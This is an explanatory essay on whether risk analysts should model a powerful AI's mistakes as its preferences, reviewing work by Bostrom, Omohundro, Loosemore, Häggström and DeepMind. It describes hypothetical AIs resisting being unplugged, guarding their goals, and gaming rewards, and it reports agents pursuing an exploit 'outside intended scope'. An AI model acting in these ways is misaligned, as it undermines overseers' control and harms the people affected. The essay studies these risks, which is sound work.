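# Treating a powerful AI's mistakes as if they were its preferences

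## What counts as a mistake for an AI with a goal

Researchers who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) ask how a powerful AI system could cause mass death or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Much of this work describes the system as an agent that has a goal and a picture of the world, and picks whichever action best serves the goal according to that picture. Such an agent can do terrible harm because its goal gives too little weight to the people in its way, or because its picture of the world is wrong. When they estimate risk, some analysts treat the AI's errors as though they were part of its goal.

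Suppose two AIs each control a programme that could cool the climate by releasing reflective particles high in the atmosphere. The release might make the monsoon fail, which would kill many of the people who depend on its rain. Both AIs release the particles. The first values those people but wrongly thinks the monsoon is almost certain not to fail. The second estimates the risk correctly but hardly cares whether they die.

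Under the equivalence assumption, an analyst estimating risk models an AI that causes harm by mistake as one that knowingly accepts the harm. The analyst replaces the AI with an imagined agent, the informed counterpart, which has true beliefs and altered values but makes the same choice. In the monsoon example, the analyst leaves out the AI's concern for the people under the monsoon and models an agent whose preferences accept their deaths.

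### Beliefs, values and expected utility

Treating an AI's mistakes as its preferences relies on the view that an agent's beliefs and desires together determine what it chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes this view as standard but not uncontroversial. Beliefs are the probabilities the agent assigns to each possibility. Desires take the form of a utility function, which gives every outcome a score, with higher scores for outcomes the agent prefers. An AI's stated utility, or its overt preferences, is the utility function that matches the goals it claims to have or that other people say it has.

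Expected utility joins the two. The agent considers the possible states of the world, meaning the things outside its control that affect the result. For each state it multiplies the probability of the state by the utility of what the act would lead to there, and then it adds up the products:

EU(act) = Σ P(state) × U(outcome of the act in that state), summed over all states

On this theory, a rational agent picks the act with the highest total. In the climate case, the relevant state is whether the monsoon is fragile enough for the particles to disrupt it. The AI controls the release of the particles but not the fragility of the monsoon.

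The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through an expected-utility calculation for a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry without an umbrella is worth 10. Taking the umbrella scores 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. Suppose the chance of rain is the same, but the three outcomes are now worth 4, 2 and 8 respectively. Taking the umbrella then scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home.

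A false belief would have had the same effect. If the original walker had misread the forecast and put the chance of rain at 0.4, leaving the umbrella would have scored 6 and taking it 5. A neighbour who sees the walker set out without one cannot tell from that alone whether the walker minds rain less than most people do or has misread the forecast. The equivalence assumption makes use of the fact that an observer cannot always tell from an agent's action why the agent took it.

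In the umbrella example, both sets of values rank the three outcomes in the same order, but the distances between the outcomes differ enough to reverse the advice. So the second climate AI need not hate anybody. It may rank every outcome just as the first AI does, and prefer that the rains arrive, yet put so little distance between a good monsoon and a failed one that some extra cooling outweighs a serious risk. Since utilities have no absolute size, "hardly cares" describes how many deaths the AI would risk for a given amount of cooling. Many writers on AI risk fear this sort of indifference most. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the danger as an AI that kills people as a side effect of pursuing its own ends. It rejects the ideas that the AI would hate people or misunderstand its instructions.

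### Errors of fact, errors of judgement and badly written goals

Here, an AI makes a mistake when it performs an act that, given the true facts, scores worse by its own stated utility than another act available to it. The true facts include the real odds, so an AI that accepts a risk it knows to be tiny has been unlucky, not mistaken, if the rare bad outcome occurs. An AI that accepts a large risk because it believes the risk is tiny has made a mistake even if the bad outcome never occurs. A mistake doesn't require carelessness, since an AI can draw the best available conclusion from poor data and still act on a false belief. Because the AI's acts are judged by its own utility, a ruthless system that harms people exactly as it planned has made no mistake.

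An AI with a goal can make errors of fact and errors of judgement. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) takes intelligence to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and an agent can fall short in any of these. An error of fact comes from a false picture of the world, as when the first climate AI relies on a rainfall model that leaves out something important. An AI with an accurate picture can still make an error of judgement, which is a fault in choosing or planning. It might know the true odds of a failed monsoon but forget to count the deaths in one branch of its plan. Or it might stop searching before it finds a slower release that would cool the climate nearly as well without disrupting the rains. The two kinds can overlap, since bad reasoning can produce a false belief, but the distinction usually shows where things went wrong.

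Bostrom allows that a very intelligent AI could still make these kinds of error. An agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational about means and ends in every domain. He also sees no general reason for an agent to remove every inconsistency in its beliefs, because doing so takes effort and many inconsistencies never do any damage. Great ability makes mistakes rarer but doesn't rule them out, and a powerful AI's remaining mistakes may be large.

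Both kinds of error differ from an AI correctly carrying out a badly written goal, though the results can look similar. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, compares this case to King Midas, whose wish was granted literally. The survey's modern example is a system that learned to play a boat-racing video game. Its designers wanted it to win races but rewarded it for points, so it steered in circles to collect points indefinitely. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) cites an agent rewarded for seeing as few unwatered tomatoes as possible. It learned to put a bucket over its head, which scored well under the reward its designers had written.

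In these cases, the designers make the mistake. In the climate version, they ask the AI for a lower average temperature and forget to mention rainfall. The AI foresees that the monsoon will fail and people will die, but its goal gives this no weight, so it goes ahead. No other action would have scored higher on its stated utility. An analyst doesn't need the equivalence assumption here, because the AI is already an informed agent that accepts the deaths.

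The word "accident" tends to hide the difference between an AI's own mistakes and its successful pursuit of a badly specified objective. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count successful optimisation among the sources of accidental catastrophe, which is reasonable from humanity's side, since nobody intended the outcome. But better prediction and planning should make an AI's own mistakes less common, while they can make a badly specified objective more dangerous. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that under certain conditions, pursuing a fixed objective of this kind leads to catastrophe because of "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence", whereas simple or even random behaviour is safe.

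Misalignment usually means a mismatch between what an AI pursues and what its developers intend, although some authors apply the word to goals and others to behaviour. It can come from a badly written goal, or from training that teaches the system a different goal from the one its designers correctly specified. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) describes two hypothetical, very capable AIs that act identically throughout training. One does its task as intended, while the other pursues something else but knows that people may shut it down if it behaves badly. This possibility somewhat complicates the definition of a mistake, which assumes that the AI really acts on its stated utility. If an AI says it cares about people and then knowingly lets the monsoon fail, its claim was probably false.

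### What the assumption does not claim

An analyst who models the first climate AI as the second makes no claim about its psychology. Economists have long used expected utility this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory may predict people's choices correctly without accurately modelling the mental processes behind them. Some economists go further and hold that preferences are patterns of choice, so two agents that would choose alike in every possible situation have the same preferences. Most philosophers disagree, according to the encyclopedia, and take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. The equivalence assumption does not depend on who is right. It requires only that the two AIs choose alike in the situations that the risk estimate depends on, which is still demanding. The analyst can easily match one fatal release by giving enough weight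 to cooling in the altered values, but a long series of choices, made as the AI learns more, is much harder to match.

The assumption has no bearing on blame either. If an AI can be held responsible for anything, one that tried to protect people and got the climate science wrong has a better defence than one that knew people would die and went ahead. The two cases still count equally in an estimate of risk, because the same number of people die in both.

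The two AIs also need different repairs. Good data on the monsoon would stop the first AI but not the second, which already has the data. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a general reason for the difference. Minds that predict well come to agree with one another because they check their predictions against the same reality, but nothing comparable leads minds that plan well to pursue the same goals. Evidence therefore tends to correct an error of fact, at least when it arrives before the harm, while an AI can learn any amount and still have an indifferent utility function.

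### Intelligence, goals and power

Arguments for catastrophic risk from AI commonly rest on two ideas, and Bostrom's paper is the standard source for both. One of these, the orthogonality thesis, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal the agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a superintelligent system could care only about the decimals of pi. The thesis concerns what is possible in principle, and Bostrom does not claim that every combination would be equally easy to build. He also grants some exceptions, such as a very simple system that lacks the memory to hold a complicated goal.

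The thesis depends on his narrow sense of "intelligence" as skill in reaching goals. Müller and Cannon object that an AI would threaten humanity only if it had a richer intelligence that included the ability to reflect on its goals. Such an AI, they argue, would not keep just any goal it started with. Bales and colleagues doubt this, since many capable people in history have threatened whole populations without giving up their goals.

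For the equivalence assumption, the orthogonality thesis establishes that the informed counterpart is possible. If a thorough understanding of the world always brought decent values with it, no AI could understand the monsoon perfectly and care little for the people under it. The analyst would then be replacing a real danger with an impossible one. Such an agent may still be unlikely, but it doesn't need to be likely to serve as a stand-in in a model.

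According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate aims are useful for a very wide range of final goals. Bostrom lists staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even an AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use more resources, for instance to keep checking that it had made them properly. Power over the world helps with most goals, including kind ones. The first climate AI believes that the release will save lives, so it has a reason to stop people from grounding its aircraft, just as the second does.

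Thorstad argues that much less follows from this than people suppose. Money would help Thorstad reach many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, because the welfare of others and the rule of law matter too. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AIs would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments do not show this. The objection is strong against predictions about what AIs will value, but weaker against the danger from the first climate AI, which has the kind of scruples Thorstad describes and releases the particles anyway because it estimates that almost nobody is at risk.

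Mistakes also make the convergence thesis less useful for prediction. Bostrom says that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the instrumental reasons it has, so the thesis best fits a well-informed version of the AI. An AI with false beliefs about its own position might not seek power that would help it, or might make a bid for power that was bound to fail.

Analysts disagree about whether to treat a powerful AI's mistakes as preferences. Those who accept the equivalence assumption hold that risk estimates should depend on what the AI will do, so a mistake and a preference with the same result can be modeled the same way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes mistakes from misalignment by whether the system knew of the harm, and proposes different remedies for each. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026)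 expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, which would make error the larger danger.

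## The case for treating mistakes as preferences

The equivalence assumption fits easily with early technical work on AI risk, because that work described AIs that had already corrected most of their own errors. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would develop certain tendencies unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. A system that pursues goals would study its own workings and improve them. As it improved, it would work out exactly what its goals were, express them as a utility function, and act more and more like the rational agent of economic theory.

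Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, applies this to a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot resists being unplugged and tries to steal resources. Flaws in its reasoning would waste those resources, so it also has a reason to fix them.

The last step relies on the expected utility theorem, which grew out of the work of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. As Omohundro states it, an agent must behave as if it were maximising expected utility for some utility function and set of probabilities, and must update those probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Otherwise it can lose resources without gaining anything it values. Somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will always want to be in a different city, so they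 will drive in circles, using up time and money without ending up better off by their own standards. Other people can exploit such flaws by offering bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss.

Competitors, in a market or in nature, create pressure to fix only the flaws they are currently exploiting. An AI that can inspect and rewrite its own design could look for every flaw in advance, and Omohundro expects it to want to remove them all, provided that this doesn't take too many resources. An AI with no flaws left in its reasoning would harm people only because of its goals or its information.

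Two years later the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a short overview of the danger, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010). The overview drew on Omohundro's work and identified the main threat as an indifferent AI that takes the resources people need to survive. It also separates an agent's aims from its results. Nobody could tell by inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but they might be able to tell that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones. Yudkowsky and colleagues therefore hope for guarantees about what an AI is trying to do, given what it knows, but expect none about the final outcome.

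In the same year, Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considered AIs that have generic preferences, are indifferent to people and might start a conflict with humanity. An AI-written abstract of the paper does not mention the equivalence assumption, and neither Omohundro's talk nor the Singularity Institute's overview states it. All three focus on an AI that harms people while competently pursuing its own goals, so the case for extending their accounts to an AI that makes mistakes is a reconstruction. It is based on how much harm is done, how simple the model is, how competent the AI is and how final the result is.

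### The harm is the same

If an AI releases particles that make the monsoon fail, people starve whether or not the AI meant well. An estimate of catastrophic risk measures how likely such an outcome is, so once analysts have judged how likely the AI is to release the particles, they can leave out its reasons.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) reasons similarly about AIs trained to maximise a reward. An AI that pursues an intermediate goal on the way to its reward may not realise that it is acting against people's wishes, or it may realise and not care. The paper mentions both possibilities in one sentence, then turns directly to the conflict with humans that could follow. The parallel is imperfect, because an AI that misreads people's wishes may still get exactly what its utility function rewards, whereas the first climate AI fails by its own standard.

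The AI's reasons start to matter when the analyst asks what would lower the risk. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the climate AI is indifferent and makes a fatal release, and a 3% chance that it means well but makes one because of a bad rainfall model. An analyst who only wants the total risk can merge the two into 5%. But if better data would prevent two-thirds of the well-meant disasters, it would lower the total to 3%. An analyst who had attributed the whole 5% to indifference would expect the data to make no difference.

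### One utility function can stand in for many errors

An AI could misjudge how the particles would affect a monsoon in many ways, from trusting a faulty satellite to misplacing a decimal point. To model these errors one by one, an analyst would need to know how often the AI makes each of them and what it does next, which nobody knows about systems that do not exist yet. With the informed counterpart, an AI that knows the risk but acts the same way, the analyst needs only one quantity, the number of deaths the AI would accept for a given amount of cooling. In a simple choice about whether to release the particles, an AI that thinks the risk is 200 times smaller than it is will act like one that knows the risk and cares 200 times less about the deaths.

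An analyst who assumes that an AI has true beliefs and a utility function can use the tools economists use to study bargaining and war. Shulman, for instance, compares what an AI could expect from cooperating with what it could expect from attacking. The assumption also makes the argument that AI poses a risk very short. Muehlhauser and Helm need little more than the premises that a self-improving AI could become too powerful to stop and that its goals might differ from ours.

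This simplicity is easy to lose, because an analyst who can choose any utility function can fit one to any behaviour. If the climate AI protected the rains on weekdays and wrecked them at weekends, the analyst could say that it valued rain only from Monday to Friday. That description would match everything the AI had done so far, but the analyst couldn't use it to predict what the AI would do on a public holiday. The informed counterpart is useful for prediction only if its values stay fairly simple, and an AI that makes different errors in different situations may have no simple counterpart.

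Some systems may not have a single counterpart either. Omohundro remarks that a system's irrationality often comes from a conflict between parts that are each rational. One part of the climate AI might try to protect the rains while another, with equal skill, tried to meet a temperature target. The particles they released together might serve neither part's values.

The risk is even harder to quantify. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds "a non-trivial grain of truth" in the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals. It adds that such quantitative claims generally require precise assumptions about how likely an AI is to have each possible utility function. An analyst who treats errors as preferences changes those likelihoods, because some AIs with harmless goals now count as having harmful ones. To work out how many, the analyst has to estimate how often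 well-meaning AIs make fatal errors, which the simplification was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Large errors may be evidence about goals

An AI able to overpower humanity would have to predict how people would react, acquire resources and carry out long plans against opposition. A system with those skills should not often defeat its own main aims by accident. If it claims to value human life and then kills a great many people, it may have made an enormous mistake or it may never have valued human life much, and a mistake becomes less likely the more capable the AI is.

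The strength of this inference depends on how often a sincere AI would go wrong. Suppose that before the release an analyst thinks the climate AI is nine times as likely to be sincere as indifferent. An indifferent AI, the analyst believes, would make a fatal release nine times in ten, while a sincere and very capable one would do so by mistake one time in a hundred. After a fatal release, the odds are:

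sincere : indifferent = 9 × 0.01 : 1 × 0.9 = 1 : 10

The analyst should now think the AI was probably indifferent. If a sincere AI were clumsier and made the mistake one time in five, the odds would be 9 × 0.2 to 1 × 0.9, or 2 to 1 in favour of sincerity. So the same disaster is much stronger evidence of bad values when a highly capable AI causes it.

Some apparent mistakes are actually preferences. Omohundro describes a chess robot that counts its wins in an internal register. If its designers told it to make that count as large as possible, it could stop playing chess and raise the number directly. An observer might think the robot had broken down, but it would be doing extremely well by its own utility function.

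The theorem behind Omohundro's prediction supports this argument less than it might seem to, because it requires an agent's probabilities to be consistent but not accurate. The first climate AI might put the chance of a failed monsoon at 0.1% and the chance of a normal one at 99.9%. Those numbers are consistent, so nobody could design a set of bets on them that was certain to take the AI's money, but the AI would still be badly wrong about the monsoon. An AI that removed all its inconsistencies would avoid many errors of judgement but could still be wrong about facts.

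The AI might also look for better data, since false beliefs get in the way of its goals. But Omohundro's condition about cost matters here, because data on a rare event can be expensive, and sometimes nobody can collect any until the event has happened. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's paper, doubts even the prediction about consistency. The theorem shows that an agent which does not maximise expected utility will lose out in certain circumstances, but it does not directly show that an AI will be driven to become such a maximiser. Omohundro also accepts that real agents can only be approximately rational.

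Inferring an AI's goals from its apparent mistakes is most convincing when the mistakes concern its own aims. A self-improving AI has a strong reason to find out exactly what it wants, and it may be able to do so by examining its own code. It has no such direct access to facts about the outside world, such as rainfall. The inference is also weaker for the moderately powerful AIs that interest Shulman, which could plausibly threaten humanity but could not be confident of winning. Such an AI might be skilled enough to be dangerous and still make large errors fairly often. Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI failures to resemble industrial accidents, so they have reason to reject the premise that large errors become rare at all.

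### The AI may learn of its error too late

Evidence of its mistake can stop a well-meaning AI from killing people, but only if the evidence arrives in time. If a single act causes irreversible harm, the AI may sincerely regret its mistake but can't save anyone, so an analyst can treat it like an AI that would have no regrets.

Yudkowsky and colleagues point out that an AI which fails with one tactic can often correct its picture of the world and try another. Rewriting its own code is more dangerous, because the AI may need to make a million changes in sequence without any of them causing a catastrophe. Even if each change independently had only a one-in-a-million chance of causing one, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%.

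An error during self-modification can also literally become a preference. In the overview's example, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die. Yudkowsky and colleagues think that most AIs would protect their goals for the same reason, if they could correctly predict the effects of changing themselves. An AI that predicted wrongly might take the pill unknowingly. It would then want to kill people, and learning about its error would give it no reason to change back. The AI would have become the informed counterpart that an analyst would otherwise have to imagine.

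But many catastrophes would take longer. The rains might weaken for some weeks before the crops failed, and the first climate AI would ground its aircraft when the early reports came in, while the second would keep them flying. Even after the crops had failed, an AI that cared about the survivors would help to feed them, which could greatly reduce the number of deaths. An analyst who uses the argument from irreversibility therefore has to show that the AI could not discover and correct its mistake while there was still something to save.

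### Would a dangerous AI notice its own mistake?

The argument so far assumes that a very capable AI could keep doing something its makers would consider an obvious mistake. Loosemore (2014) denies this in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. The nanny is an AI that decides to put everybody on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure, because its designers told it to maximise human pleasure. Loosemore also discusses an AI, imagined by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, that learns about happiness from pictures of smiling people and then fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had objected that this AI would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one, and Loosemore thinks the objection is reasonable.

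His own argument is that any real AI would know that its reasoning sometimes goes wrong. It would know that its more abstract concepts match the world only loosely, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it has to cut its searches short for lack of resources, when exactly where it stops can affect its conclusions. So if its programmers told it that the dopamine drip was plainly not what they intended, it ought to suspect that its reasoning had gone wrong in this case.

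To continue anyway, the AI would have to treat its conclusions as beyond question. Loosemore calls this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility and argues that no superintelligent system could accept such a direct contradiction between the doctrine and its knowledge of its own errors. He expects it would redesign itself to remove the contradiction and become safe in the process. He also dismisses Omohundro's predictions, because he thinks only an AI governed by the doctrine could pursue efficiency so single-mindedly.

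Loosemore associates the doctrine with AI designs that reason with explicit statements about the world and maximise a calculated score. He observes that nobody has built such a system with anything close to general human ability. He favours designs in which many weak constraints influence each decision together, as he believes they do in people. A single badly worded goal would then have much less effect on what the system did. This is a reasonable point about design, but not every system of the second kind is safe, since his working examples in 2014 were the world's seven billion humans, some of whom knowingly do terrible things.

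*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reply to Loosemore, argues that the frightening scenarios never relied on the doctrine. In its account of Yudkowsky's view, the AI would believe the protests and understand that its programmers did not want the drip and now saw its goal as a mistake. It would go ahead because nobody had programmed it to want what its programmers want. In a 2011 passage that Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky had already warned against picturing an AI as a ghost that reads its own code and decides whether to obey it.

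On this account, the AI and its programmers can agree about every fact but differ over the standard that would make the drip a mistake. If the AI's goal is to do what its programmers intend, the drip is a mistake by its own standard, because it has misjudged their intentions. If its goal is to produce as much pleasure as possible, the drip may be the right choice, and the AI can learn from the protests what its programmers want without sharing their goal. It can take Loosemore's reasons for self-doubt seriously and check again whether the drip produces the most pleasure, but that check would not lead it to ask whether pleasure is the right thing to maximise.

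Designers could try to make the programmers' intentions part of the AI's standard. Loosemore suggests separate code to check the AI's goals against what the programmers said they wanted. Yudkowsky had also liked the idea, but feared that designers could get the checking code wrong too. An AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains until they were satisfied. Loosemore finds this odd, since the AI was supposed to consult the programmers before it acted. A rule that requires honest consultation before any action would forbid the rewiring, but a rule that rewards approval can reward it. Loosemore's optimism depends on the designers having successfully written the consultation rule, and it is not obvious that a clever AI would fix the approval rule for them.

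The reply to Loosemore supports the equivalence assumption only by showing that some apparent mistakes are already preferences, as an analyst who infers goals from blunders would expect. But an AI that wants to follow its programmers' intentions can still misunderstand them, or be wrong about the monsoon. Loosemore's argument has force in these cases, because such an AI knows it makes errors and wants other people to correct them, so a protest gives it a reason to stop. An informed AI that prefers the same outcome already knows everything in the protest and has no such reason. Treating the two as equivalent would be safe only where nobody had a chance to object or the AI had no chance to respond.

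### Whether understanding would change the AI's goals

The informed counterpart would be unstable if the knowledge the analyst adds led it to give up its altered values. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise this kind of objection to the standard argument that AI could cause human extinction. They reconstruct the argument with two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true.

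Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think the word "intelligence" means something different in each. To escape human control, an AI would need general intelligence, which is more of the kind humans have. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a goal that someone else has set. If the premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion does not follow.

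Müller and Cannon think instrumental intelligence is not enough to make an AI dangerous, and they use game-playing programs as an example. A chess program can beat every human player without threatening anyone, because it deals only with the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it could also win by seizing the electricity supply or killing its opponents. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They see no reason why an AI that could think as broadly as the general could not also ask whether its goal was worth pursuing.

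Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary superintelligent version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. According to the standard argument, this AI could work out that it might win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it apparently could not work out that killing all humans has negative utility, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. They call it arbitrary to suppose that the AI can have the first two thoughts but not the last two.

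Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go player could consider any thought that a person can, but greater intelligence makes an agent better at rejecting falsehoods, such as the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. Suppose "negative utility" means winning fewer games of Go. Then the claim that killing all humans has negative utility is false if the killing leaves the number of wins unchanged, and the player would reject it because it is intelligent.

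Somebody could instead define negative utility as a loss of pleasure or an increase in suffering across all conscious beings. The Go player could then agree that killing everybody has negative utility, but Häggström sees no reason why it would care. As in the dispute over the dopamine drip, the AI can understand a standard and apply it correctly without using it to choose what to do.

Häggström gives the same kind of answer about reflection. An AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible might wonder whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It would compare the two goals by the number of paperclips each would lead to. An AI devoted to ecosystems would probably make fewer, so the paperclip AI would keep its goal. It could still switch in unusual circumstances. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy it and every paperclip in sight, but offer to maintain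 a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it switched to preserving ecosystems. It would then switch, because doing so would result in more paperclips.

Häggström's answer has an exception, which he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order. It applies if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and anyone who discovers them feels compelled to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold. If they did, the AI might not keep its paperclip goal, and he admits that his defence of stable goals is partly circular because it assumes that such goals are possible. People might still not be safe, since it could be morally better to replace them with something that feels more pleasure. He concludes that the exception lowers the probability of catastrophe, but not to zero.

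Häggström notes that there are also possibilities in between. An AI's goals might change as it reflected and settle at one of a limited number of end points, which would leave its designers only a restricted choice. Armstrong, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who suggested this way of looking at the problem, argues elsewhere for a narrow version of the orthogonality thesis. He holds that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, and that people who could build an AI of human ability could give it an extremely broad range of goals. Indifference to human life at some of the possible end points would be enough for the equivalence assumption.

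Häggström's answer works best for an AI that has a definite final goal and knows what it is. He observes that people are often unsure of their final goals, and may not have any, so they try out different aims and pick up new ones from those around them. An AI could be the same. If the first climate AI were unsure how much the lives under the monsoon mattered, and its view shifted with the last argument it had heard, an informed counterpart that matched one of its decisions might not help predict the next.

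## The case for keeping mistakes and misalignment apart

A single figure for the total risk from AI does little to help developers choose which safety measures to build. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, therefore sorts the ways AI could severely harm humanity into four groups, based on the measures that would prevent them. Misuse is harm that a user deliberately gets an AI to cause. Misalignment is harm that the AI knowingly causes against its developer's intent, while a mistake is harm that the AI did not know it would cause. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, so changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

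In DeepMind's example of a mistake, an AI running a power grid does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line, burns it out and causes a power cut. A recent hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face shows what knowing harm can look like. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) recounts that AI agents recognised that nobody had intended the attack but continued with it. One noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope" but went on because the task was otherwise impossible and other agents were doing the same.

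DeepMind judges harm by the developer's intent, not the AI's goals. If an AI running a power grid unknowingly burned out a power line, DeepMind would call that a mistake even if the AI didn't care about its customers and had lost nothing it valued.

### What it means for an AI to know

DeepMind calls an AI's behaviour misaligned if the AI causes harm for an intrinsic reason that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the AI could in principle predict, which means that it must be present in the AI or in its training. DeepMind says the AI "knows" such a factor, using the word much more broadly than usual to cover both the AI and the process that trained it. The AI need not be able to state the factor when asked, just as a person may be unable to state an unconscious bias. It is enough that researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal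 activity, to detect it.

An extrinsic reason for harm is something in the AI's surroundings. Suppose an AI makes a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and nobody has told the AI. The harm depends on the funeral, so the joke is a mistake.

DeepMind divides intrinsic reasons into wrong inputs to training, such as bad data or badly chosen rewards, and flaws in the model's thinking, which can be in its beliefs as well as its goals. On this account, a lending system that rejects too many applicants from minority groups is misaligned if some part of the model responds to the applicants' group membership, whether or not the system has goals.

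Lack of ability is harder to classify. DeepMind's present-day example of a mistake is an AI that misses the sarcasm in something it read and seriously advises people to add glue to pizza to make the cheese stick. Presumably nothing inside the AI marked the suggestion as a joke. If a probe showed that the AI had recognized the sarcasm and passed on the advice anyway, the same answer would count as misalignment by DeepMind's definition.

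### False beliefs that come from training

This broad sense of "know" has a surprising result, which DeepMind illustrates with an AI that trades stocks. Training rewards the AI for making money and penalises it when its trainers catch it trading on inside information, so it also rewards profitable fraud that goes undetected. Training may then favour an AI that can "honestly believe" its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it has forgotten the fraudulent step.

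DeepMind classes an AI's honest false belief as misalignment, even though it sounds like a mistake. The trainers rewarded the wrong thing, and some part of the model may track whether anyone will catch a given trade. Both reasons are intrinsic, so the AI's sincerity does not change the classification.

The first climate AI, which cares about the people under the monsoon but underestimates the danger to them, could be mistaken or misaligned, depending on why it underestimates the danger. If a satellite instrument has failed and the AI has no way to tell, its false belief about the rains has an extrinsic cause, and the release is a mistake. Suppose instead that its trainers rewarded it whenever a government approved one of its plans. Governments prefer plans that look safe, so training would favour an AI that sincerely underestimates risks, and DeepMind would call that AI misaligned. In both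 cases the AI has the same concern for people, holds the same false belief and causes the same number of deaths.

Many errors of judgement would also count as misalignment by this test. If the AI has the correct odds of a failed monsoon but leaves the deaths out of one branch of its plan, the AI contains all the information an overseer would need to reject the plan. But the boundary between mistakes and misalignment is uncertain here, because DeepMind also attributes some mistakes to a lack of capability. Its example is an AI that splits a large problem into nested parts. The process working on one small part may not have the overall aims, and the process combining the parts may have no record of how they were solved. DeepMind treats this as a source of mistakes, although the missing information exists elsewhere in the same system.

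DeepMind bases its distinction between mistakes and misalignment on its proposed remedy, informed oversight. Overseers can rule out misalignment if they know everything the AI "knew" when it produced an output and are right to endorse the output given that knowledge. If they examined the stock trader closely enough, they would find the part that tracks detection. They could examine every part of the AI that made the funeral joke and find nothing wrong, because the AI didn't know about the funeral. The same would be true of an AI that designed a new compound with unexpectedly destructive properties, like the fictional ice-nine in Kurt Vonnegut's *Cat's Cradle*.

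DeepMind therefore groups some sincere errors with bad values, but for a different reason from the one behind the equivalence assumption. That assumption depends only on what the AI chooses, so it applies to both the AI with the failed satellite and the one with the wrong rewards. DeepMind groups an error with bad values only if inspecting the AI could reveal the error, which excludes the failed satellite case.

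### Judging an AI by what it is trying to do

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defines misaligned behaviour more narrowly, as behaviour that the designers did not intend and that results from a problem with the AI's objectives. He too uses a stock trader as an example. If an AI tries to make money for its owner but loses it by misjudging a share price, its behaviour is unintended but not misaligned. Carlsmith compares this kind of failure to an employee giving a bad presentation, and misalignment to an employee stealing from the company.

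By this definition, the climate AI whose trainers rewarded reassuring plans is not misaligned if it really cares about the people under the monsoon. The case of DeepMind's fraudulent trader is less clear. If it wants to trade honestly but is wrong about what honesty requires, the fault is in its beliefs. But if it tracks whether anyone will catch it, its real objective may be to make money without getting caught.

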